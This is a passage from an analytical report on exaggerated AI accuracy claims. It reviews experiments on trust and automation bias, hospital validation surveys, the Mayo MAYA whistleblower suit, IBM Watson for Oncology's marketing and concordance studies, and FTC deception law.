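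Seeing a model perform badly weakens the effect of a false accuracy claim but may not eliminate it, according to two follow-up experiments. In the first, with 757 new subjects, claiming 90% accuracy instead of 60% made no significant difference once subjects had seen the model get only 55% right. The second, with another 1,042 subjects, used a wider gap between claims, 50% versus 90%, and the claim still had an effect regardless of the accuracy subjects had observed.

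Hospital staff seldom get experience as clear as that of Yin and colleagues' subjects, who were given a score after twenty cases and worked with models that were often wrong. If one summary in 1,000 has a severe error, a nurse who has carefully checked 500 of them has a 61% chance of having seen none, and so has little reason to doubt a claim of 1 in 50,000. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the same speed-dating task and found that people relied heavily on the accuracy they had observed, even though it came from only a few trials. A run of good summaries could easily make a false claim more convincing.

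Warnings attached to individual answers do not reliably counteract a headline accuracy figure. Rechkemmer and Yin also showed subjects how confident the model was in each prediction. These scores changed how likely people thought the model was to be right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. Stated and observed accuracy did affect whether they followed it. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) had 175 adults compare the sizes of crowds and identify similar-looking animals with a model's help. Even on tasks that people mostly got right on their own, they trusted wrong recommendations, including when they could see that the system was not confident. Four kinds of information about the system all increased trust.

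Stating a machine's accuracy can increase people's trust in it even when the accuracy is poor. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) tested this with a task in which people tried to detect deception. They trusted the machine more when they read that it was right 50% of the time than when they read nothing about its accuracy, although 50% is no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. Explaining the figure as a frequency (how many cases out of a given number the machine gets right) removed nearly all of that effect.

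Other experiments give more reason to think honest figures help. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people judged whether statements were lies and could switch to an AI's guess. Those who knew nothing about the AI expected it to be right about 60% of the time, however accurate it was. When the researchers disclosed the true accuracy, people switched less often to the two weaker AIs and just as often to the best one, which was right 60% of the time. In an experiment with 184 people solving logic puzzles, Fregosi, Vicente Holgado and colleagues found that well-calibrated confidence scores improved decisions by about 20%. This result is more encouraging than the speed-dating one, perhaps because the scores were worth following.

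*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies made a system's accuracy easier to understand but did not improve how people used it. Participants relied on the system too little, possibly because they overestimated their own ability.

### How many errors reviewers catch

A high accuracy claim may cause harm even if the deployer keeps human review, because reviewers who trust a product may check it less carefully. In the rule, d would then fall along with the deployer's estimate of p.

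A study of radiologists reading mammograms, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, gives some idea of how far d can fall. It used 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI missed a finding (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). The median reader's sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% when the AI had missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that readers also spent less time looking. Fourteen cases is a small sample, and a test set with so many AI errors is unlike ordinary screening, but the drop is large.

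If reviewers caught only 40% of severe errors (d = 0.4) instead of 80%, reviewing all 200,000 summaries at a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 would let 120 severe errors through instead of 40. The total cost would be $1.6 million, and review would still save $400,000 a year, down from $1.2 million. A manager who assumed that "a human checks everything" would not know that reviewers were missing most of the errors.

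Reviewers' tools also matter. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI answers against a source document. Some people had only the document, some also saw relevant passages from it, and some saw an AI-written explanation. Both kinds of help made checking faster without reducing overall accuracy. But the explanations led people to accept more answers and miss more of the AI's errors, while the passages led them to accept fewer answers. When the answers were lists or summaries, people with either kind of help were somewhat less accurate than those with the document alone, probably because short extracts leave things out. A vendor that adds an AI explanation to speed up review may therefore lower both c and d, and the hospital has to measure both to know whether it has gained anything.

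Recovery rates were lower still in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people solved visual reasoning puzzles. They overcame a wrong AI prediction 16% of the time when it came with an AI-written explanation and 38% of the time when it came with a probability. This is weaker evidence about hospitals, because people working alone solved only a quarter of the puzzles and so often didn't know the right answer, while a nurse with the patient's record open is better placed to find it. None of these three experiments varied the vendor's claims, so they show that d can be low but not how much a sales figure lowers it.

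### Whether professional buyers discount sales claims

Yin and colleagues paid their subjects $1.50, plus at most $4 in bonuses, for a task with no consequences. One might reply that professional buyers know vendors exaggerate and adjust for it.

Many health professionals are sceptical. One interviewee in *Bridging perspectives*, a study of what makes AI succeed in health care, said that "the real-life performance of AI tools is never what is being marketed". Dermatologists were also sceptical in practice in the experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They kept their own correct answer against wrong AI advice 86% of the time. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice only 10% of the time, and their accuracy barely improved.

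The dermatologists' behaviour seems to conflict with that of the radiologists, who made errors by following the AI. The dermatologists may have differed because they had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. In any case, clinicians' scepticism is only a partial defence against a false claim. It can stop them from following bad advice, but it also wastes good advice that the hospital has paid for, and it cannot help with outputs that nobody reviews.

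Discounting every claim by the same factor does not solve the problem either. A manager who assumes that vendors understate their error rates tenfold would read 1 in 50,000 as 1 in 5,000 and still skip review. The manager would choose review only if the discount exceeded a factor of 12.5. The hospital would then be protected from the vendor whose true rate is 1 in 1,000, but it would also pay $400,000 a year to review the work of a vendor that told the truth. A larger discount therefore replaces one kind of mistake with the other unless the buyer can tell the vendors apart.

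Some buyers also know too little about AI to question vendors' claims. Many of the city employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed felt behind on AI, especially in smaller cities. One procurement specialist admitted not knowing what the risks were and therefore being unable to protect the city from them.

### What buyers check

Deployers can check a claim most directly through local validation, which means testing the product on their own cases. Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals to measure how common this is. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 65% of the hospitals used AI or predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

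The 82% that Chang and colleagues reported for accuracy in 2024 includes hospitals that tested only some of their models, so comparing it with Nong's figures would probably exaggerate the improvement. In 2023 figures from ONC, the federal health IT office that published Chang's study, the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models was 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. These are so close to Nong's figures that her team was probably counting the same thing. By that measure, the shares rose to 71% and 57% in 2024, a moderate improvement.

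Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, looked at a somewhat wider group, including hospitals whose models run outside the patient record. About 47% of hospitals tested most or all of their models for accuracy, tested them for bias, and monitored them after launch, and 33% did none of these. Like the figures from Chang and colleagues, these are self-reported.

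The hospitals that most need to check vendors' claims are less likely to do so. Fierce Healthcare reported that local testing was more common at hospitals with higher margins, at those in larger systems, and at those that built their own models, which have no vendor's claim to verify. Nong said that poorer hospitals buy "off the shelf" models that may suit a different population from their own patients. An overstated AUC is also most likely to go unnoticed at these hospitals.

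Hospitals tested models that predict inpatient risk more often than models used for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong and colleagues suspected that hospitals wrongly see administrative uses as lower risk. The hospitals may be right about billing codes, where an error often does little harm. Their view is harder to defend for outpatient follow-up, because a model that overlooks a high-risk patient can do serious harm with nobody there to notice.

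Careful hospitals seem to adopt generative AI later. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already used it in 2024 with those planning to adopt it within a year. Hospitals that carried out all three checks on their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be already using generative AI than hospitals that carried out one. The researchers suggest that the careful hospitals could have moved sooner but wanted better evidence first. A survey cannot establish that, and hospitals that ran no checks were also slower than those that ran one, presumably for other reasons.

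In 2024, 32% of hospitals used generative AI and another 25% planned to within the year. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% were using it in 2025, which suggests that about one hospital in five adopted it without having planned to a year earlier. Of the hospitals using it, 85% had tools from outside developers other than their electronic health record vendor, and 61% had tools from that vendor. The figures on local testing all concern predictive AI, which is easier to test than software that writes text.

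*Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* describes how McLeod Health, a large nonacademic health system, carefully evaluated software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. McLeod first excluded vendors with doubtful data security or finances, then compared four vendors' products in a live simulation with patients and clinicians from several specialties, and began a 90-day pilot in October 2024. This process is a good way to find out whether the software fits the work and saves time, but it is less effective at finding rare errors. A hundred simulated visits would have a 90% chance of never producing an error that occurs once in 1,000 notes.

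Prospective users in Europe interviewed for *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* wanted to know what a tool was for, what it added to the current standard, how the vendor had validated it, what its limits were and how people might misuse it. But city employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors often cited intellectual property to refuse basic requests, including requests for accuracy broken down by demographic group. Some cities now send vendors a standard disclosure form, the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, but vendors have declined to fill it in.

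The price thresholds that exempt cheap tools from a city's review have little to do with accuracy. A procurement director said they were meant to "triage risk" by dollar value. That may work for furniture, but a free chatbot can do a lot of harm if it gives residents wrong advice about their benefits.

Vendors often provided no performance evaluations after the purchase. One city that had bought a gunshot detection system got neither results nor guidance from the vendor on how to assess it, so its staff had to devise their own measures. Four of the 19 interviewees described evaluating products themselves, and one valued this as protection against selective reporting by vendors. Seven thought monitoring should be the vendor's job. Their reluctance to do it themselves is understandable in a small department, but as some employees recognised, a vendor has little reason to report that its product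 is getting worse.

### How warnings get lost inside the deployer

A deployer can have the right information and still make the wrong decision, because the people who have the information often don't make the decision. Several employees told Johnson and colleagues that they ran their city's AI reviews but had no power over the final purchase, and that products went ahead even after the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. Elsewhere, reviewers did have that power. One IT director turned down a product after the vendor said that basic performance information was "proprietary", because city policy required an AI review before any purchase and did not allow vendors to give that answer.

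Reviewers may also never hear of a product. In some cities, departments such as the police could buy technology without consulting IT, and vendors added AI features to software that cities already had under contract. When AI is added this way, no one decides to buy it, so there is no obvious occasion to ask about its accuracy.

An ONC survey found that 74% of hospitals made more than one group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four groups. The survey does not show whether these groups catch one another's mistakes or each assume that another is dealing with the problem.

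A lawsuit against the Mayo Clinic contains the most detailed account of warnings that allegedly had no effect. Traci Tamiko Eto, Mayo's former director of research operations, filed it in federal court in Minnesota on July 6, 2026. Part of the lawsuit concerns MAYA. MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* describes MAYA as Mayo's own digital assistant, so the disputed claims came from inside the hospital rather than from a vendor.

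According to DHInsights' *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Mayo Clinic’s AI puts patient data, safety at risk* (2026), Eto alleges that she reported problems with a study of MAYA in November 2024. She says the study team overstated what the tool could do, deleted unfavourable results, and put unapproved software into a live clinical workflow. She also says ten other whistleblower reports accused people on the study of trying to hide a 67% error rate. Two executives allegedly approved the study anyway and exempted it from review by the institutional review board, which protects research participants. Eto alleges that when she pressed for a reason, one of them replied that fixing the problem would require "political capital" that he was not prepared to use.

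Eto alleges that Mayo then excluded her from projects, put her on a performance plan, told her in September 2025 that it was cutting her position, and dismissed her that December. She is suing for retaliation under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, and under two employment laws. Mayo told MPR News that it is committed to developing and using AI responsibly, that its research complies with the law, and that it does not comment on pending litigation.

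So far the public has heard mainly one side of the story, and a lawyer told DHInsights that even fast cases of this kind take two to three years. The press accounts do not explain what the 67% measures. If it were the share of outputs with a serious error, reviewing each one for $2 would save money unless an error cost less than about $4, and no plausible discount would make the tool safe to use unchecked. If it counted trivial slips, the executives might have had a reasonable case for going ahead. Eto alleges that they skipped an independent review, which could have settled what the figure measured.

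If Eto's account is right, people with authority already had the information. DHInsights reports a similar allegation about an earlier dispute over how Mayo removed identifying details from patient data. Eto says a senior official did not dispute her reading of the rules, but objected that another review would slow research and weaken Mayo's position against competitors. More disclosure does little to address such an objection, because the person making it already knows about the problem.

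Buyers can find it difficult to stop using a product even when everyone agrees that it has failed. Employees in several cities told Johnson and colleagues that they regretted contract terms once harms had appeared, and that they struggled to turn off AI features built into software the city could not do without. One city stopped paying for Zoom because its AI notetaker made staff uncomfortable, but a video service is fairly easy to replace. A hospital that has spent years and millions of dollars adapting a product to its own patients loses much more by abandoning it, as the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas found after buying from IBM.

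## IBM Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology, an IBM product that went on sale to hospitals around the world, is easy to confuse with a related system that MD Anderson paid IBM to build. Both applied IBM's Watson technology to cancer treatment and began in 2012, but the MD Anderson system was custom-built and never went into clinical use.

### From a quiz show to the clinic

Watson is a computer system that IBM built to answer questions in ordinary English. Science-Based Medicine recounts that in 2011 Watson won a televised match on the American quiz show Jeopardy! against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful players in the show's history. The win made Watson famous but was little evidence that it could help with cancer. A quiz question has one right answer that someone can look up, whereas oncologists often disagree about the best treatment for a patient and, even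 afterwards, may not know whether another would have worked better.

In March 2012 IBM signed an agreement with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, to develop a commercial product, according to Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system*. IBM was selling it by about 2014. Hospital staff entered a patient's details, and the software listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (worth considering) or red (not recommended), with supporting articles.

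Much of what outsiders know about Watson for Oncology comes from a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, whose reporters interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and others. Scientific American also published the investigation, as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought, and paid extra to link the software to their medical records.

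IBM's marketing emphasised the amount of text the software had taken in. By December 2015 this came to nearly 15 million pages of medical content, including more than 200 textbooks and 300 journals, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine*. An IBM sales representative said the software could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. When STAT asked whether relying on one hospital made the advice biased, Deborah DiSanzo, the head of IBM's Watson Health division, replied that "the bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have". IBM later said she had meant Watson in general.

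### How the software produced its advice

About two dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering determined Watson for Oncology's recommendations, rather than the 15 million pages. They decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment the software should recommend for patients with those characteristics. The software searched the medical literature only for background and supporting studies.

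STAT's reporters watched three oncologists and five IBM engineers prepare the software for bladder cancer. The group had to choose a recommendation for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder rarely cured such patients, and the radiation oncologist said that not every decision had a trial to support it. The group still had to assign a colour to the recommendation. A doctor using the software elsewhere would see the same green rating whether it was based on a large trial or on the judgement of three people.

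The articles Watson cited to support its recommendations did not always fit the patient. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, said that the software sometimes recommended a taxane for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kang normally used this type of chemotherapy only after such spread. The study Watson cited was of patients whose cancer had spread, and the software could not explain why it had chosen the drug.

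Keeping the advice current also took a lot of work. Mark Kris, who led the training at Memorial Sloan Kettering, said treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed worldwide within a week of one conference presentation. His team then had to add the new literature and cases.

IBM said that the recommendations drew on data from real patients, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). But IBM's internal documents blamed the company's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering for training the software on a few hypothetical cases and the preferences of a few specialists, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*.

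IBM's statement may have been partly true, because the bladder cancer team planned to add real Memorial Sloan Kettering cases in later sessions. But those cases would only have reinforced the doctors' preferences, because the software did not learn from whether the patients lived or died. A hospital that heard "data from real patients" could reasonably, but wrongly, have thought that the software had compared how patients fared under different treatments.

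Invented cases also tend to leave out complications. A complication that affects one patient in 100 has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 200 real cases chosen at random, but it appears in 200 invented cases only if the trainers think to include it.

Advice from a few experts can still be valuable. Andrew Seidman, one of Watson's trainers at Memorial Sloan Kettering, called the result of this training "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that his colleagues' long experience was the next best thing to randomised trials. A hospital that wanted Memorial Sloan Kettering's opinion was getting roughly that, and IBM's press releases named Memorial Sloan Kettering as Watson's only trainer.

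Some customers nevertheless misunderstood what they had bought. The chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, believed the database held information on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best. The medical director of thoracic oncology at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida described telling patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation".

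### Customers with and without oncologists

By September 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, but only two were in the United States. It sold better in India and Southeast Asia. According to Best Practice AI, IBM told reporters in July 2018 that 230 hospitals used the product and that it had "supported care for more than 84,000 patients". These figures measure adoption and don't show that the advice was good, or even that doctors followed it.

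At Jupiter, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering patients' details. For a 73-year-old with lung cancer, the software recommended chemotherapy that the oncologists had already chosen. One of them said the accompanying articles had made him more confident, but he had learned nothing new about treating the patient. He would probably have noticed if the advice had been wrong.

Doctors at a hospital in Mongolia's capital followed the software's recommendations nearly 100% of the time, according to Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand and whose company owned most of the Mongolian hospital. The Mongolian hospital employed no cancer specialists, and its doctors probably caught a far smaller share of the software's errors than the oncologists in Florida did.

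The Mongolian patients may still have benefited, because the alternative was a generalist with little or no training in cancer. Chen called this "the kind of thing that IBM is dreaming about". But Andrew Norden, a former deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health, told STAT that he didn't think any computing system was ready for use without some expert human oversight. The Mongolian hospital had the most to gain from the product but lacked that oversight.

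### The audit of MD Anderson's project

MD Anderson, a University of Texas hospital in Houston, signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. It wanted an "Oncology Expert Advisor" that would read patient records and research, suggest treatments and match patients with clinical trials. The first stage cost $2.4 million, according to The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence*. The project started with one form of leukaemia and expanded to others, then to lung cancer. CIO reports that the IBM contract was extended 12 times. According to Ars Technica, by September 2016 the hospital had paid about $39 million to IBM and nearly $23 million to the consultancy PwC, which was supposed to write a business plan.

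The university published an audit of the spending in January 2017. The auditors found that MD Anderson had awarded only one of seven service agreements through competition. It had also set some fees just below the level that required approval from the university's governing board, and had spent donations before receiving them. The auditors found evidence of proper review and approval for two of the ten invoices they sampled.

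Lynda Chin, who led MD Anderson's Watson project and was married to the hospital's president, kept it outside the IT department's normal procedures because she considered it research. In Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, she said that IT leaders had attended weekly meetings and could have objected. She also denied that the hospital had paid for work it did not receive, saying that the vendors had delivered, though not exactly what contracts written 18 months earlier described.

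The university's chancellor accepted that goals shift in research, but wrote that the records were too incomplete to show whether the vendors had met the revised goals. Chin may have been right, but the hospital could not prove it. Flexible goals are reasonable in research, but they make it hard to hold a vendor to its claims unless someone writes down each new goal before the vendor sends the bill.

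The audit is much weaker evidence about the technology, because the auditors stated that they were giving no opinion on the system's scientific basis or capabilities, which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. They recorded that the system was not in clinical use, that IBM had ended support for the pilot on September 1, 2016, and that IBM's agreement described the system as "not ready for human investigational or clinical use". MD Anderson had also switched to Epic's record software, and nobody had adapted the system to read its records.

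IBM made the same point in its reply, which Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017) printed in full. IBM said the report had "assessed procurement practices, not the value or functionality" of the system. Two sentences later, IBM cited the same report for a finding that "Watson achieved 90% accuracy in lung cancer decision support".

The auditors wrote that oncology staff had told them of an internal pilot with an accuracy "near 90 percent", but they had not measured accuracy themselves. They also wrote that the system needed significant updating before further testing. IBM presented the staff's account as a finding of the state, left out the need for updating, and did not explain what counted as an accurate decision.

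### What concordance measures

IBM's main evidence for Watson for Oncology was concordance, the share of cases in which the software's advice agreed with the treatment a hospital's own doctors chose. In *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, a blog post about studies presented at a large cancer conference in 2017, IBM wrote that the software agreed with expert physicians "in the vast majority of cases". It reported concordance of 96% for lung cancer at Manipal, a cancer centre in Bangalore, India, and 83% overall at Bumrungrad. At Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea, the rate was 73% for high-risk colon cancer and 49% for certain stomach cancers.

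High concordance with doctors doesn't establish that the software's advice is correct. Suppose each patient has one best treatment, and the doctors choose it 80% of the time. If the software agrees with them in 93% of cases, it could be right anywhere from 73% to 87% of the time. It is right 73% of the time if the doctors are right in every disagreement, and 87% if the software is. A hospital should follow the software over its doctors only in the second case, but the concordance rate is the same in both.

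Low concordance is just as ambiguous. Several treatments are often acceptable, so a disagreement need not be anyone's mistake.

Concordance is also a poor measure of benefit. When the software recommends what the doctors would choose anyway, it does not change the treatment, though it may reassure them or save them a search. It can improve treatment only when its recommendation differs from theirs and they change their minds. A hospital with good oncologists therefore needs to know what happens in those cases, which the concordance rate does not measure. A high rate is more useful to a hospital without oncologists, where the software takes the place of the experts whose choices it matches.

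The software's effect on patient outcomes is hard to measure. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studied 175 patients in China and compared the survival of the 117 whose treatment matched the software's advice with that of the rest. But the two groups may have differed from the start. If doctors depart from standard treatment mostly for frail patients, those patients may die sooner whatever the software recommends. A trial that randomly gave some doctors access to the software would avoid this problem, but IBM had not run one when STAT investigated.

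IBM took high agreement as a sign of quality and attributed the 49% agreement for stomach cancer to differences in local guidelines and available drugs. That explanation is plausible, but it applies to the high figures too. Hospitals that follow American guidelines will tend to agree with software that American doctors trained, whether or not the software is any good.

Some readers mistook Watson's agreement with doctors for evidence that its recommendations were effective. Cancer Health wrote that the 2017 conference studies had shown Watson "was capable of creating effective treatment regimens". Concordance studies cannot show this because they do not track patient outcomes.

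Dutch researchers planned a more informative test. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* proposed comparing the software's advice on colon cancer with the national guideline, treatment by treatment, on a scale from −2 to +2. This scale can distinguish a mild difference in preference from a recommendation that the guideline rejects, while a yes-or-no count treats both the same.

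Even a measure as crude as agreement with doctors could be useful to a buyer. A hospital in Copenhagen tried the software and found that its doctors agreed with it in only about 33% of cases. The head of the centre there thought it gave too much weight to American studies, and the hospital did not buy it. Although the doctors had not proved the advice wrong, they had learned that they would reject most of it, which was a good enough reason not to pay for it.

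### Why the Indian and Korean results differ

Two studies found very different rates of agreement with Watson for Oncology. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepulveda et al., 2018) compared the software's recommendations with those of Manipal's tumour board, a panel of specialists who discuss each case. *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology, a Cognitive Computing Decision Support System* (Lee, Ahn et al., 2018) compared Watson's recommendations with the treatment that Gachon's patients had received.

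| | Manipal, India | Gachon, South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 638 with breast cancer | 656 with colon cancer |
| Compared with | The tumour board's recommendation | Treatment given to patients seen from 2009 to 2016 |
| Counted as agreement | "Recommended" or "For consideration" | "Recommended" only |
| Agreement | 93% | 48.9% |

Part of the gap comes from how the studies counted agreement. Lee and colleagues also reported that 65.8% of cases were "acceptable", which is probably the rate when orange options count as well as green. If so, counting orange options accounts for about 17 of the 44 percentage points between the studies. It also lets software score higher by listing more options, since a longer list is more likely to include the doctors' choice.

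In the Manipal study, Somashekhar and colleagues also had the doctors review cases a second time, because the board had made its original recommendations between 2014 and 2016, while the software's advice dated from 2016. The board reviewed only the cases where it had disagreed with the software, without being told which recommendation was whose. This was a sensible way to allow for new drugs and guidelines, but it could only raise the concordance rate, because the board did not review the cases where it had agreed with the software, some of which might have turned into disagreements.

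The patients differed too. At Gachon, agreement was 63.8% for patients under 70 and only 20.2% for those aged 70 or over. These figures imply that about a third of the patients were in the older group. If only a tenth had been, agreement would have been about 59% with the same doctors and software. Lee and colleagues attributed the low rate mainly to age, insurance reimbursement, and differences over chemotherapy after liver surgery and over biologic drugs. Recommending a treatment that insurance won't cover doesn't help the hospital much, even if the treatment is medically sound.

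IBM's 73% for colon cancer came from *Use of a cognitive computing system for treatment* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study at Gachon. Norden co-authored both that study and the Manipal one. STAT found that all but one of the studies available in 2017 came from a paying customer, had IBM staff as co-authors, or both. These ties do not make the figures false, and different patients or counting rules could explain why the same hospital later reported 48.9%. But a buyer who read only IBM's post would have seen the higher number.

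Early reports of the Manipal study left out the rule for counting agreement. HMP Global Learning Network gave an overall concordance of 90%, with 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had. These figures cannot all use the same measure, because an overall rate must fall between the rates for the two groups that make it up. The lower figures may count only the "Recommended" options. If so, a hospital that treats many patients with advanced cancer should have expected the software's first choice to match its doctors' choice in less than half of those cases.

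### The internal slides

In July 2018 STAT published the contents of slides that Norden had presented inside IBM in June and July 2017. According to Healthcare Dive, the slides cited "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and raised serious questions about how IBM had built the product. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* notes that IBM's specialists and customers had identified these errors while the company was promoting the software around the world.

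One example was a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The software suggested chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug whose label warned of severe or fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT it believed the advice came from a test of the system, not from a real patient's care.

An oncologist would probably have caught this mistake, but a generalist might not have. One such case among Manipal's 638 would have lowered the concordance rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, the same amount as a harmless preference for a different drug would have.

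The slides also quoted a doctor at Jupiter who told IBM that the product was "a piece of s—" and that the hospital could not use it for most cases. The doctor said the hospital had bought it "for marketing" and in the hope that IBM would achieve its vision. That same summer, IBM's blog post cited Jupiter as a place where Watson had helped a patient with lung cancer. Its author signed as deputy chief health officer, the title Norden held.

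If the doctor was right about the hospital's motives, more reliable accuracy figures might not have prevented the purchase. A hospital that wants to advertise a famous AI system can do so from the day it signs the contract, regardless of how good the system's advice turns out to be.

IBM replied that it had improved the software in response to customers' feedback and new evidence, and had issued 11 releases in the previous year. It may therefore have fixed some of the errors described in the slides before the public read about them. But IBM did not publish a before-and-after test, so hospitals could not tell which errors had been fixed.

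Nobody has linked the unsafe recommendations to an injured patient. Morris (2018) wrote in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that no patients were harmed, while Healthcare Dive reported only that none had died as a result. Many customers had oncologists who made their own decisions, which makes serious harm less likely. However, the studies IBM relied on measured Watson's agreement with doctors and did not count injuries. A hospital without specialists could easily have mistaken a death from the wrong drug for a death from cancer.

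### Optimism and deception

IBM eventually withdrew Watson for Oncology. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, for an undisclosed price.

The failure began when IBM put the product on sale without evidence that it improved treatment, and the later concordance studies could not provide that evidence. IBM's marketing made matters worse by suggesting that the advice came from a huge body of data, when it came from a few doctors at one hospital. The hospital in Copenhagen ran its own test and rejected the product, while the head of Hackensack Meridian misunderstood where the recommendations came from. The last safeguard was an oncologist who made the final decision, and this seems to have worked at hospitals that had one.

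Much of what IBM promised looks like honest optimism. Its executives told STAT in 2017 that the product was in its infancy and needed more data on real patients, which they would hardly have said if they were trying to hide it. Norden may well have been sincere when he dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial first, comparing it to demanding a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is poor, because nobody doubts what happens without a parachute, whereas patients at most of these hospitals already had an oncologist.

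IBM's statements about where the advice came from are harder to excuse. Its engineers were in the room when doctors chose the colours, so the company knew how the software worked. Individual executives may have been confused, as DiSanzo perhaps was. But by the summer of 2017 a senior official had told colleagues about the hypothetical cases, and a year later IBM was still saying that the advice was based on real patients' data, although its own documents contradicted this. The published accounts do not show who approved that statement or what they had read.

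The evidence therefore suggests that IBM was optimistic about what the product would become and deceptive about what it already was, although it does not prove that any one person was deceptive. Commercial incentives made both the optimism and the deception easier to sustain. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and researcher, told STAT that a trial was "too risky" for IBM because hospitals were already buying the product and a disappointing result would have been very bad news for the whole company.

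## Consumer protection enforcement against false AI claims

IBM's executives may have believed much of what they said about Watson for Oncology, but sincerity is little defense under US advertising law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead, but not that the seller meant to deceive or that any buyer believed the claim.

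### Deception and substantiation

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead buyers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The agency presumes that express claims and claims about health, safety or efficacy are material, so the materiality of an error rate in a sales brochure is seldom in doubt.

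Under the FTC's standard, a seller whose claim has several reasonable meanings is liable if any of them is false. IBM's statement that Watson drew on data from real patients may have been true of some training cases, but that would not excuse the false impression that the software had learned from patients' outcomes.

Accurate fine print may not make up for a false headline, because reasonable buyers may read only the headline. A seller can also break the law by using a false claim to get its first meeting with a buyer, even if the buyer learns the truth later. This rule fits AI purchases well, because an impressive figure can put a vendor on the shortlist months before anyone reads the technical documentation.

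The second duty is substantiation, which means that an advertiser must have evidence for a factual claim before making it. The FTC (1984) reasons that an objective claim implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, so a seller without one deceives customers about the evidence even if the claim is true. If an advertisement mentions a level of support, as in "tests prove", the seller must have at least that much.

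When a claim doesn't state how much evidence supports it, the evidence a vendor needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. A claim about a hospital error rate calls for strong evidence because patients could be injured if it is false. But evidence about rare errors is expensive, and experts have not agreed on how to count them.

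A vendor must have evidence for a claim before advertising it. A vendor that publishes a figure first and tests it afterwards has broken the law even if the test confirms the figure. In practice, the FTC often considers it inappropriate to sue once later evidence has proved a claim true, so a vendor that guesses correctly will probably escape enforcement.

A regulator can prove that a vendor's error rate is unsubstantiated much more easily than it can prove that the rate is false. It only needs to see what evidence the vendor had on file, whereas proving the rate false requires knowing roughly what the true rate is, which could mean checking hundreds of thousands of documents. A hospital can likewise ask a vendor for the evidence it held on the day it first published the figure, which the vendor should already have.

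### Why the law can protect businesses

Consumer protection law can also cover claims made to a hospital or a school district, because section 5 applies to practices "in or affecting commerce". The FTC's 1983 statement gives the example of a drug advertisement aimed at doctors, which the agency would judge by the knowledge and sophistication of doctors rather than of the general public.

A vendor can try to use a buyer's sophistication as a defence. It could argue that a hospital's IT committee knows an AUC is not a percentage of correct answers, and that argument might succeed if the figure is accurate and the committee misread it. The defence is much weaker when the vendor's error rate comes from its own unpublished review, because even a reasonable expert who cannot see the cases may have to take the vendor's word.

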